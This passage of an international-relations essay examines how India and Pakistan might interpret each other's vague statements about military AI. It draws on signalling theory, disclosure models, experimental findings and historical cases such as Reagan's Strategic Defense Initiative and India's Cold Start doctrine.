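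If a state does not take the step, the rival's belief that it is hostile falls to 0.23, because 160 of the 700 states that would not take it are hostile. This inference works only if the rival would have noticed the step, which is more likely with troops on a border than with new software in a bunker.

How strongly a vague statement about military AI suggests hostility depends partly on how many ordinary states talk the same way. An analyst who asks only whether a hostile state would talk this way will conclude that it would, and may mistake that for proof of hostility. The proportion of ordinary states that make broad remarks about AI is probably high, since they can do so to secure budgets, to gain prestige or because their plans are unfinished.

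A rival can easily overcount repeated statements. If it treated ten such speeches as independent evidence, each with a ratio of 1.125, its belief would rise from 0.40 to 0.68. But if all ten came from one set of talking points, the last nine would add almost nothing. Consistency can still be informative when the speakers had chances to say something else. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its future AI, Patell and Guest (2026) say they think sustained diplomacy gives those rivals some evidence about American priorities, but that the evidence is noisy because the rivals know diplomats speak strategically.

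### Costly signals

A costly signal is a word or act with consequences that would deter a sender who did not mean it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, divided such signals into two types. Leaders tie their hands when they expose themselves to later punishment, usually by voters or other domestic audiences, if they fail to follow through. They sink costs when they take on a burden immediately, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type. They do better on average by tying their hands, although the ability to do so creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged as a puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to work in every real case.

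Quek (2020) argued in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon's two types of signal were too few. Fearon's types differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what happens later. Combining these distinctions gives four types, so Quek added instalment costs, which the sender incurs later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs now but can partly recover by keeping its word. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost, while the guards, maintenance and risk of accidents are instalment costs. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because a state that does go to war recovers some of the cost in lives and property saved.

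*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the four kinds to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it falls due if the sender breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Heavy spending on test facilities |
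| Instalment | Later | No | Continuing checks on AI systems, or accounting for how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the sender can offset part of it | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

In the reducible example, an army pays extra for a targeting program that shows an officer why it chose a target. The explanations are worth the money if officers use them to check the program's choices, but not if the army means to let the program run alone. A rival who saw the purchase could take it as some evidence that humans would stay in control, though the feature would also help the army find faults in a weapon it later planned to use without human control.

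Real signals are usually of more than one kind. Mobilising troops is the textbook example of a sunk-cost signal, but it also makes a war easier to win and a retreat harder to explain at home. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the examples in the mainstream literature and found almost no clear cases of a pure sunk-cost signal. Spending on AI test ranges would also be a mixture, since an army gets better weapons from them whether or not a rival is watching.

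Experiments suggest that costs can make a signal more credible. Quek found that sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs did so only when they were high, whereas reducible costs helped even when they were low. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon studied members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, as well as the public, and found that tying hands and sinking costs both changed how the two groups judged a leader's resolve. The politicians' answers are better evidence about real decision-makers than students' answers would be, although answering a survey about an imaginary crisis is still very different from being in one.

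Most of this research is about threats, where the sender wants the observer to believe it will fight, but reassurance is harder. Patell and Guest consider a rival who fears that the United States will use powerful AI to threaten its survival. A restrained America would incur a sunk cost to calm that rival and avoid a preventive war, but so would an aggressive America, because it has even more to gain from being left alone until it is ready. If 60 per cent of hostile states and 60 per cent of ordinary ones would incur the cost, Bayes' rule leaves the earlier belief at 0.40, however large the cost is. Instalment costs have the same weakness.

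Tied-hands signals are slightly more effective, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. The same doubt applies to promises between Indian and Pakistani leaders. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising, such as money that a state forfeits if it breaks its word, though they concede that governments have hardly tried this. Their case is also extreme, because it assumes that the winner might escape all later punishment. No drone purchase would allow India or Pakistan to do that, so moderate costs should reassure them more than they would reassure states in Patell and Guest's worst case. Another difficulty does apply to India and Pakistan, which is that ministers and generals leave office, and a rival may learn little about the next government's aims from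 a signal about the current one's.

A government may also send signals without meaning to. CSET notes that companies can see costs differently from governments, and that an observer may misread what a company says. After Field Marshal Munir's meeting with Powerus, the company's co-founder disclosed the first drone order. An Indian analyst could take this as a leak, a sales pitch or a message that Pakistan's army preferred not to deliver itself. A sales pitch is the safest guess, because a start-up looking for customers has commercial reasons to announce a sale.

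### When free words still inform

In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. The exchange was private, so German voters could not punish their government for backing down, and no troops moved. Russia still expected Germany to support Austria after that. Trager argues from this case that statements can inform an adversary even when the sender gives up nothing by making them.

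This is because being believed can be dangerous. Russia might have reacted to the German reply by allying with France, Germany's bitter enemy since their war six years earlier. A German government that cared little about Austria would not have taken that risk, so replying at all showed that Germany cared.

In Trager's model, one state decides whether to threaten another over a disputed issue. The target then chooses whether to give way and whether to prepare for war, after which either state may attack. Making the threat does not directly affect either state's payoffs. In his worked example, the target initially sees a 14 per cent chance that the other state would fight over the issue. The chance that the target would answer a threat by arming and then going to war is 34 per cent. States that would suffer badly in a war therefore keep quiet, and only 46 per cent of possible senders make the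 threat. These include every state that would fight, so a threat raises the target's belief to about 31 per cent, while silence lowers it to zero. The target gives way 66 per cent of the time after a threat and never without one.

The target therefore learns something from the verbal threat alone, but it still thinks the sender probably would not fight.

The mechanism fails if the target cannot usefully prepare or seems almost certain to give way, because a threat then carries no risk and every state makes one. It also fails if the target is very likely to arm, because a state that really means to fight then says nothing, hoping to catch the target unprepared. Trager gives the example of Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, where a warning would probably have led Iraq to ready its air defences rather than stop building. Silence can therefore come from the most determined state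 as well as the least, and a warning would have prevented some of the wars that follow.

The minister's sentence fits this mechanism poorly. Someone making a threat states what they want and what will happen otherwise, so the target can comply. "Every threat" contains no demand, so a neighbour who wanted to comply would not know how. The minister does risk prompting the neighbour to buy more air defences or move closer to China, and accepting that risk reveals a little about his priorities. India would reveal far more by privately warning Pakistan that it would use its radar-hunting drones if Pakistan moved a particular missile battery, because India would be accepting the risk that Pakistan responds by moving the drones' targets.

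Jervis described how loose talk can become true, a point Trager mentions in passing. If one state professes hostility and its neighbour arms in response, the first may then have good reason to be hostile, even if it had planned nothing. A minister who exaggerates an AI programme to please voters could likewise prompt a rival to arm, and a few years later his country might need the weapons he hinted at.

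*Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020) discusses a book in which Trager later tested his ideas on British diplomatic papers from 1855 to 1914. British officials drew far more of their conclusions about other powers from diplomacy than from military factors such as weapons programmes. They also learned more from threats by weaker adversaries, because a weaker state risks more by making a threat. If that holds in South Asia, a Pakistani threat should be more informative than an identically worded Indian one.

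The roundtable includes some good objections. The political scientist Anne Sartori points out that diplomats write to impress their superiors and win arguments, and that a foreign office is bound to record more about diplomacy than an army would. Marcus Holmes objects that how much a state sacrifices by making a move depends on who is judging it. When Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, visited Israel in 1977, his foreign minister resigned and the Arab League expelled his country. Israeli defence officials still feared a trick, and Israel's leader, Menachem Begin, remained unconvinced that Sadat wanted peace. Holmes adds that intentions change, so what a state learns in a crisis lasting weeks may be of little use in an arms contest lasting decades.

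Trager replies that intentional communication always needs some prior shared understanding, and that his models depend on what each side expects of the other. This seems to me the weak point for India and Pakistan.

Todd Hall notes in the same roundtable that European diplomats before 1914 shared a fairly clear set of rules. No comparable rules yet exist for remarks about military AI, so a phrase that one army regards as routine could strike the other as a warning.

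### Why silence can look damning

A rival also has to decide what to make of the details the minister left out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, concluded that buyers should assume the worst when a seller could prove the quality of a product but doesn't. The argument applies only when nobody can fake the evidence. *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of the field, calls this a verifiable information game, in which each type of sender has a message that only that type can send.

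In a simple example, a military AI programme is equally likely to be any of five types, with danger running from 1 to 5. Each government can prove its type without expense or difficulty, and each wants its rival to think the danger is low. If all five types stay silent, the rival assumes the average danger, 3. Types 1 and 2 are less dangerous than that, so they prove their types. Only types 3, 4 and 5 are then still silent, and the rival raises its estimate for a silent government to 4.

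| Types still silent | Their average danger | Who gains by giving proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4, 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. At the end only type 5 is silent, and a rival who assumes the worst is exactly right.

The result changes if giving proof is harmful, as it is when showing a system to inspectors would also teach the rival how to defeat it. Suppose the harm from disclosure is 1.2 on the same scale. Type 1 still gains by speaking when the rival assumes 3. The average of the others is then 3.5, so type 2 also gains, because speaking lowers the rival's estimate by 1.5. The remaining types, 3, 4 and 5, have an average of 4. Type 3 would lower the estimate by only 1, so it stays silent and the process stops. A rival who still assumes 5 now overstates the danger by 1 on average, and by 2 when it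 faces type 3.

The rival's pessimism affects which types speak. If the rival treats silence as 4.5, type 3 does better to speak, since 3 plus the 1.2 burden of speaking is 4.2, which is lower than 4.5. Types 4 and 5 stay silent, and their average is 4.5, so this outcome is stable too. In both cases, treating silence as 5 is too pessimistic.

Some governments have no proof to offer. Suppose proof is free again, but half the governments of each type cannot produce it. Out of 100 governments, 50 are silent because they have no proof, and their average danger is 3. Among the other 50, types 1, 2 and 3 prove their type, while the 20 governments of types 4 and 5 stay silent so that the rival cannot tell them from those with no proof. The average danger of all 70 silent governments is about 3.4. If nine governments in ten had no proof, it would be about 3.1, and the rival would learn almost nothing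 from silence.

Military AI is probably closer to this last case than to the original model. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would have to be sure that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that no others exist. The technology for checking known systems is immature, and ruling out hidden ones might require tracking much of a country's computing power. A minister with no settled plan is even worse off, because he has nothing to show an inspector.

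The model also assumes that the rival knows which way the sender wants to mislead it. A government that hopes to deter an attack wants to look dangerous. Type 5 would then be the first to offer proof, type 4 would follow, and the only silent government would be type 1, the least dangerous. If governments wanted to look harmless, the same silence would indicate the most dangerous type. Officials may want to frighten a neighbour, calm it or impress their own voters, so a rival must work out which before it can infer anything from what a speech leaves out.

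### Taking vague words at their worst

The best argument for reading vague statements sceptically is that the disclosure argument applies to them too, because they withhold some information. Suppose a government proves only that its programme lies somewhere between 2 and 5. If the programme were a 2, the government could have proved it, so the rival rules out 2. The rival then rules out 3 and 4 for the same reason and concludes that the programme is a 5.

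Drawing a conclusion from missing details depends on the statement being true and on the sender having been able to say more. A rival can't be sure of either with the minister's sentence, because he may be exaggerating and he may have nothing more exact to say. The disclosure models therefore give a rival good reason to ask why he left out the task and the target, but not to assume that he is hiding an autonomous weapon.

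Experiments show that ordinary people are often not sceptical enough about silence. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, so silence should have suggested a low number. Senders reported high numbers and tended to withhold low ones, but receivers still guessed too high after silence, as senders correctly expected. For example, if senders withheld only 1s and 2s, a good guess after silence would be 1.5, and a guess of 2.5 would reward them for hiding the number. Receivers did better when the researchers repeatedly told them the true number afterwards.

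In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) let senders stay silent or give any range that contained the true value. They compared this with a version in which senders had to give the exact value or say nothing. Senders used vague ranges to make poor values look better, and some receivers interpreted them too favourably.

Laboratory players know what the sender wants, know that every report is true and can sometimes learn from their mistakes within minutes. If they guess badly, they lose only a little money. A military analyst has to guess at the motive and allow for lies, and feedback may take years to arrive, if it arrives at all. But the analyst can check a speech against satellite images or tenders, which the players could not do. The experiments show that people have trouble working out what silence means even in a game with five numbers and no lying, but it would be unwise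 to conclude from them that armies are too trusting.

A planner may also prepare for the worst without expecting it. Suppose preparing carries a loss of 1, and being caught unprepared by a hostile neighbour carries a loss of 10. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of hostility is above 0.10. In the Bayes example, the planner's estimate is 0.40 before the minister's statement, 0.43 after it, and 0.23 when no costly step follows. The planner should prepare in all three cases, so the statement does not change the decision.

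That calculation leaves out the neighbour's reaction. If the preparations would alarm it into arming too, their total harm might be 5, and preparing would make sense only at a probability above 0.50. The planner should then prepare after the costly step but not after the vague statement.

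## How observers have judged rivals' intentions in practice

A planner who made that calculation would treat a vague speech as weak evidence and drone units kept at the border for months as strong evidence. Archives, experiments and interviews suggest that officials often judge differently. Some discount a rival's actions, even burdensome ones, that do not fit what they already think, while others trust a friendly meeting over an intelligence file. Colleagues in the same government can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event.

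### Old beliefs and new evidence

Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people fit new information into the beliefs they already hold. He drew on laboratory psychology and many cases from diplomatic history. In an extreme form of this habit, the "inherent bad faith" model, an observer sees malice whatever the rival does.

The standard example is John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, whom the political scientist Ole Holsti studied in 1962. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles attributed the cut to economic weakness. He said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. A larger Soviet army would presumably have alarmed him too, so the Soviet government could do little with its army to improve his opinion.

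Jervis thought it was sometimes reasonable to interpret new evidence in light of existing beliefs. Evidence is rarely self-explanatory, and a scientist who dropped a well-tested theory after every odd measurement would make little progress. If a neighbour has attacked three times, it is sensible to worry when its tanks move. The mistake is to then count the tank movement as further support for the belief used to interpret it.

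Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a neighbour is hostile, and the neighbour buys some radars. Hostile and ordinary states are equally likely to buy radars, so by Bayes' rule the estimate should stay at 60 per cent. But the analyst is already suspicious, sees preparation for an attack, and treats the purchase as twice as likely to come from a hostile state. The estimate rises to 75 per cent, and after five such purchases it reaches 98 per cent. The analyst would feel that the case was overwhelming, although none of the purchases was evidence of hostility.

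Jervis also thought that people see other governments as more united and more calculating than they are. This matters for military AI, where officials often contradict one another because nobody has settled the policy. If an Indian general promised drones that choose their own targets and a civil servant promised that humans would always decide, an analyst in Pakistan might suspect deliberate deception, when the two officials may simply not have consulted each other.

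He also suggests that people can explain away contrary evidence more easily when it arrives in small pieces than when it arrives all at once, because they test each piece against a belief that is still intact.

### Leaders and intelligence services

For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo, who also worked on the Knesset survey, looked for such habits in more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and in interviews with former officials. She compared how leaders and intelligence services judged an adversary's long-term intentions in three cases: the United States and the Soviet Union under President Carter, the same two countries in President Reagan's second term, and Britain and Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

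She tested three explanations. The "capabilities" explanation is that observers judge a rival by the size and growth of its forces. The "behaviour" explanation is that they look at other costly acts, such as joining a binding treaty or invading a weaker country. Her own explanation, "selective attention", is that leaders rely on vivid information and on whatever seems revealing in light of their personal theories, while intelligence services rely on what they know best, which is usually weapons.

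If observers judge a rival by its behaviour, their opinion should change when it signs an arms control treaty, whereas if they judge it by its capabilities, their opinion should change only when it actually gives up missiles. To tell these explanations apart, Yarhi-Milo checked when each change of mind happened and whether officials themselves gave the treaty or the missiles as their reason. The records strongly supported a third explanation, selective attention, and gave the other two mixed support.

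Soviet intentions were hard to judge during the Carter years because Soviet actions gave conflicting evidence. The Soviet Union was building up its forces and intervened in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980, but in June 1979 it also signed the SALT II treaty limiting nuclear forces. Carter, his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, had access to much the same intelligence but interpreted Soviet behaviour differently. Brzezinski took the Soviet intervention in Ethiopia in 1978 as a sign of wider ambitions, and later said that SALT lay buried in the sands of the Ogaden, the region where the fighting took place. Vance saw local opportunism and wanted to protect the arms talks. Carter changed his mind most sharply after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and told a television interviewer so within days.

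Yarhi-Milo is most interested in the vivid information leaders get from personal meetings. She argues that they rely on it heavily and often ignore their own experts, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Keren Yarhi-Milo*. In September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word, but German troops occupied Prague six months later.

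Yarhi-Milo did not try to decide which observers were right, which would have required knowing what German and Soviet leaders believed about their own intentions at the time. All her observers served Western democracies, because the records of other states are too thin for this kind of work, so officials in Delhi, Islamabad or Beijing may not divide in the same way.

If Indian and Pakistani leaders judge each other by vivid impressions, and their intelligence analysts judge by counting weapons, military AI would cause trouble for both groups. The leaders seldom meet, so their vivid impressions are more likely to come from a terrorist attack, a captured pilot or a video of a drone strike. A minister's general remark about AI is dull by comparison, but film of a drone swarm is vivid, and a leader might read too much into it. Analysts would learn too little, because their strength is counting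 weapons and software is hard to count.

### Hawks, doves and the same gesture

Yarhi-Milo expected hawks, people who already think badly of a rival, to dismiss even costly friendly acts as tricks or signs of economic need. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) examined a similar idea in two survey experiments on the American public. Both dealt with conciliation, where one country makes a costly gesture to show another that it means no harm. Those who had needed the least reassurance changed their beliefs most, so the gesture moved doves and hawks further apart.

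An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a hawk thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a neighbour is hostile, and a dove puts the chance at 30 per cent. The neighbour then withdraws some troops. If both think that 30 per cent of hostile states and 60 per cent of ordinary ones would do this, the hawk's estimate falls to 54 per cent and the dove's to 18 per cent. The gap narrows from 40 points to 36. But suppose the hawk suspects a trick and thinks that 55 per cent of hostile states would withdraw troops. The hawk's estimate then falls only to 68 per cent, while the dove's still falls to 18 per cent, and the gap widens to 50 points.

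The hawk's arithmetic is correct in the second version. The disagreement is about how a hostile state would behave, and the withdrawal cannot settle it.

Members of the public who answer surveys have no secret intelligence and no responsibility for the result, but a good deal of survey research suggests that political elites respond to experiments of this kind much as ordinary people do. The finding is also about reassurance, so it offers little direct evidence of how people interpret threats. It implies that reassurance may be least likely to persuade the suspicious generals it is meant for.

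### Two countries that both feel misunderstood

The closest evidence on India and Pakistan comes from a King's College London project. *Communicating Deterrence* (Homan, Dewey and colleagues, 2021) examines how people understand the two governments' statements about nuclear deterrence. The project ran from the winter of 2020 to the following spring and combined a review of official statements with interviews, a roundtable, a survey of experts, and surveys of 50 members of the public in each country, who answered in Hindi or Urdu.

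Most of the Indian experts thought that Pakistani decision-makers did not correctly understand India's nuclear doctrine, while most of the Pakistani experts thought they did. The answers reversed for Pakistan's doctrine, so each group thought that its own side understood the other but was not understood in return. Homan and colleagues call this result "only anecdotal", and the number of experts was small. But the result fits Jervis's view that people who know their own intentions assume those intentions are obvious to everybody.

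India and Pakistan have trouble judging each other's intentions partly because both say they follow "credible minimum deterrence", a phrase neither has properly defined. The first two words conflict, because a state that wants its threat to be credible after an attack needs more weapons and more kinds of launcher, and its arsenal then no longer looks minimal. Pakistan's military has also changed its wording, dropping "minimum" in 2010, replacing the phrase with "full spectrum deterrence" in 2013, and settling by 2017 on a formula containing both phrases. An Indian analyst could have read the 2010 omission as a change of policy or as careless drafting.

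The meaning of even technical-sounding words depends on where the listener lives. India developed its short-range Prithvi missile for battlefield support, but Pakistanis regard it as a strategic weapon because it could reach Lahore from the border. Indian officers may consider missiles kept 100 kilometres from the border to be in storage, while Pakistani officers see them as close to deployed. When American negotiators asked after the 1998 nuclear tests for ballistic missiles to be kept at least 100 kilometres from the Indian border, Pakistan objected that the request ignored the country's size and shape.

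Indian and Pakistani analysts also disagree about how much nuclear signalling Pakistan did in the crisis of February 2019, when it shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. Pakistan's military spokesman announced a meeting of the National Command Authority and added, "I hope you know what the NCA means". The prime minister, Imran Khan, warned publicly about miscalculation. The head of India's foreign intelligence service reportedly conveyed India's message in a secret telephone call to his Pakistani counterpart at the time, Asim Munir, who is now field marshal. Indian forces also reportedly received orders to ready mobile missile batteries. Pakistani analysts told Homan and colleagues that their own side had kept nuclear signals to a minimum, while Indian analysts described the two public statements as open nuclear signalling. The Indian analysts may not have known about the call,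 which the press reported only later.

The two public surveys are too small to represent either country, but they suggest that few ordinary people know the specialist meanings of strategic terms. When asked what "deterrence" meant, 14 per cent of the Pakistani participants and 18 per cent of the Indian ones mentioned anything nuclear. Several people thought "confidence-building measures" were about self-esteem. Strategic analysts in both countries work in English, so an official who speaks carefully in English may be speaking mainly to other specialists, while everyone else hears the statement second-hand.

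### Reagan's missile shield

On 23 March 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars. SDI is a useful case because it began with a speech about a technology that did not exist, and some Soviet papers are now open.

Reagan's *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983) is less vague than the minister's sentence about AI. It states a task, destroying ballistic missiles before they land, and names the Soviet Union as the threat. It does not specify the kind of weapon, the cost or a schedule, though Reagan warned that the work might continue past the end of the century. He promised only research, said it would respect the 1972 ABM Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and denied seeking superiority. He conceded that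 defences, "if paired with offensive systems", could seem to support an aggressive policy.

The same speech called for modernising America's offensive nuclear forces, so Reagan was announcing the very combination he had identified as one that would look aggressive. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), 80 per cent of the speech's 4,500 words were about rearming against the Soviet threat. Haste may have contributed. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, Reagan noted that work on the speech had taken about 72 hours and continued right up to the deadline.

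Within days, Soviet leaders accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. They reasoned that a weak missile shield is far more useful to the side that strikes first, whatever its builders intend. Suppose the Soviet Union has 1,000 missiles and an American shield can stop 100. If the Soviet Union attacks first, 900 get through and the shield is nearly useless. If the United States attacks first and destroys 900 on the ground, the shield can stop the 100 that are left.

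This was ordinary strategic reasoning on both sides. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* quotes an American intelligence estimate from the same period with a similar conclusion about Soviet missile defences. Other American measures strengthened Soviet suspicion, especially more accurate missiles and the coming deployment in Europe of new ones that could hit Soviet territory at very short notice.

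Western writing about the US Strategic Defense Initiative long relied almost entirely on American sources, as Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* points out. Podvig instead used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. Kataev's papers show that different parts of the Soviet state interpreted the programme differently.

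The scientists doubted that it would work soon. Soviet engineers had tried for years to build lasers powerful enough to destroy warheads, but gave up in 1978 after falling short. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of such weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The armed forces ran their own studies.

The defence industry, by contrast, was enthusiastic. In July 1985 it won approval for two large collections of research projects, one on ground-based missile defence and the other on weapons in space. Many of the projects were years old, and the space collection included almost every Soviet launcher and satellite programme, even the Mir space station. Calling the projects a response to the Americans probably made funding easier to get. The experts' doubts did not prevent the approval, and their reports may even have helped, since they recommended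 continuing the research.

An American weapons test prompted a Soviet weapons project in a way that Reagan's speech proposing SDI did not. In November 1984 the United States carried out its second test of a missile that a fighter aircraft could launch at a satellite. The test was not part of SDI. Two weeks later the Soviet government approved a similar weapon. By contrast, in the third quarter of 1983, after the speech, the commission that ran the Soviet defence industry had about 20 meetings on its agenda, and none dealt with anything linked to Reagan's proposal. However, his government did not formally establish SDI until 1984, so the commission had little to discuss in 1983.

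Soviet officials became calmer about SDI as they learned more. Two days after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, which broke down over missile defence, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American system. The proposals were mostly cheap and used technology the industry already had. Missiles could burn their engines for less time, or rotate so that a laser would not heat one spot. One design gave a missile five to ten separate second stages, so that the defence would face many targets early in the flight. None of these measures went into service as part of that programme, but knowing of them gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate. By late 1987 they had in effect dropped their objection to SDI.

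Distrust and America's other missile programmes, including the planned deployment in Europe, explain the first Soviet reading of Reagan's speech better than its wording does. Reagan's assurances had no visible effect on that reading. The large Soviet programme of 1985 owed at least as much to the defence industry's desire for funding. Podvig finds no sign that the programme added much to the strain on the Soviet economy, because few of its projects were new.

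The scientists who doubted SDI's technology were on firmer ground than the leaders who doubted Reagan's motives. The United States had spent more than $60 billion on the programme by the end of the century without producing a working system, according to the Center for History and New Media's *Primary Sources*. The leaders were right that a working shield could support a first strike, but Soviet papers cannot show that Reagan wanted one for that purpose. Doubt about American motives made the programme look more dangerous, while doubt about the technology made it look less so.

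Kataev's collection is slanted because it comes from one official who worked close to the defence industry. A similar collection from the general staff or the intelligence services might emphasise military fears more and budgets less.

### Cold Start and the Nasr

India's Cold Start plan was a response to its army's slow mobilisation after gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001. India blamed Pakistan for the attack, but its strike corps took at least three weeks to reach the border, which gave Pakistan time to mobilise as well. The two armies faced each other for about six months without a war. In April 2004 India's army chief announced the new plan, under which smaller "integrated battle groups", each combining different branches of the army, would attack within days and seize or damage limited objectives before Pakistan was ready.

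This announcement was far more specific than most statements about military AI. Pakistan knew whom the plan was aimed at, what kind of force India would use and why, but not whether India's civilian leaders had agreed to the plan, what would trigger it, or when India would form the battle groups.

In February 2010 the US embassy in Delhi described India's Cold Start war plan as a mixture of myth and reality in a secret cable, which WikiLeaks released later that year. The embassy accepted that the plan existed but doubted that India had the resources to carry it out quickly or that the government would choose to. It noted that India had not used the plan after gunmen killed more than 160 people in Mumbai in November 2008, and suggested that having the plan might be worth more to India than using it.

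That September the army chief, General V. K. Singh, said that there was nothing called Cold Start, though he added that the army had a number of contingencies and options. He may have meant that India had no plan for a quick limited attack, or that it had one under another name. Homan and colleagues record that the 2004 concept was called "Pro-Active", with Cold Start as its other name, so his denial could be read the second way. Pakistan could learn little from the denial, because India had good reason to make it whether or not such a plan existed.

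Seven months later, in April 2011, Pakistan tested the Nasr, the short-range nuclear missile it had built to answer Cold Start. Work on the missile must have begun well before Singh spoke. Pakistan also responded with conventional forces, holding a series of military exercises between 2009 and 2013 and then announcing a new doctrine meant to pre-empt an Indian attack.

In January 2017 India's new army chief, General Bipin Rawat, told the magazine India Today that the Cold Start doctrine did exist, for conventional operations. Six months later Pakistan's army chief, General Qamar Bajwa, said that the Nasr had poured cold water on it. Yet in August 2021 the Indian press still reported that the army would have its first battle groups ready by the end of September, more than 17 years after the doctrine was announced.

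In this case, India announced its plan long before it had the forces to carry it out, and Pakistan reacted to the announcement. Pakistan had reason to take it seriously. The mobilisation of 2001 had shown that India would consider going to war over a terrorist attack, and the plan was an obvious response to what had gone wrong then. India also already had the larger army, so Pakistani officers only had to imagine it being used faster. Because they already distrusted India, they assumed the worst about what the announcement left open, such as whether the politicians had agreed to the plan.

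Pakistani officers have not always sounded frightened of India's army, which complicates this account. In 2015 Kidwai described the conventional balance with India as healthy and called nuclear weapons a backup. If he meant it, Pakistan could have met Cold Start with conventional forces. Perhaps Pakistan built the Nasr to discourage limited war of any kind and used Cold Start as a convenient justification. No Pakistani equivalent of Kataev's papers is open to settle the question, and most explanations come from officers who were defending the missile.

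Pakistan's sceptical reading was right that the plan existed, as Rawat confirmed, but it seems to have been wrong, or at least many years early, about India's readiness to carry it out. The embassy's judgement of that readiness was more accurate. Nobody outside the Indian government can say whether India would have used the battle groups had they been available. Its restraint after the Mumbai attacks, before the Nasr had been tested, suggests reluctance. Restraint since 2011 is much harder to interpret. When Indian troops stay on their side of the border, as they did in May 2025, Pakistani officers can credit the missile, while Indian officers can say that no invasion was planned.

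The American embassy also had less to lose than Pakistan did from underestimating Cold Start. Its diplomats risked embarrassment, while a Pakistani planner who made the same mistake might lose territory. Pakistan's preparations therefore do not prove that its officers misjudged the odds. They may have made a different error by underestimating how the Nasr would affect Indian calculations.

### From missiles to software

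Both cases became famous because a rival reacted. Neighbouring states have ignored many other grand announcements about weapons, and few historians write about those. The two cases therefore show how a vague statement can lead to a strong response, but not how often that happens.

Changes in military software are also harder to see than the weapons and forces in these earlier cases. Soviet officials could watch an American rocket test, and Indian officials could watch the Nasr fly. Indian battle groups would need barracks, vehicles and exercises. An army can change a drone's software without any of these visible signs. The Soviet decision came a fortnight after the American satellite-weapon test, which shows how quickly a government can respond to something it has seen. When the change is in software, a government may have only its rival's statements to respond to.

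Velikhov's commission also had the advantage of being able to estimate American progress from years of Soviet failure with similar lasers, and its estimate left more than a decade to reconsider. A country can learn something about a rival's military AI from its own experiments, but the field moves too fast for any estimate to stay useful that long, because a weapon that experts consider impractical may be in service a few years later.

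Vague statements may also make countermeasures harder to plan. Soviet engineers knew that a shield had to stop missiles in flight, so they could work on making missiles harder to stop. Pakistan knew that Cold Start relied on armoured columns and built a weapon to use against them. A general who hears only that a neighbour will use AI "to meet every threat" does not know what to counter. He could wait for more information or prepare against whatever worries him most, which for a nuclear-armed state is likely to be a threat to its nuclear weapons.

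## Tools with both civil and military uses

A general who learns which AI tool a neighbouring country has bought may still not know what it will be used for. A program that sorts satellite photographs, for example, can measure a wheat harvest or count an army's tanks, and it has the same name in both cases. People call such tools "dual-use", but they use the term for three different distinctions, and an official who clarifies one may leave the others unclear.

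### Three meanings of "dual-use"

"Dual-use" most often describes a tool with both civil and military uses, and it has only that meaning below. Some people also use it for equipment that serves both defence and attack, such as a tank, or for a missile that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Four examples show that a tool can fit one of these meanings without fitting another.

| Tool | Civil or military? | Defensive or offensive? | Conventional or nuclear? |
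|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-image classifier | Open: it can map floods or count aircraft | Open: it can warn of an attack or help to plan one | Open: it depends on what the user looks for |
| Vulnerability-finding model | Open: banks and armies share much software | Open: the user can repair a flaw or exploit it | Open: the flaw may be in either kind of system |
| Drone | Open for small models, clearer for large armed ones | Open: it can patrol a border or cross it | Mostly conventional, though it can search for nuclear targets |
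| Missile that takes either warhead | Military | Open: it can retaliate or strike first | Open, perhaps until it lands |

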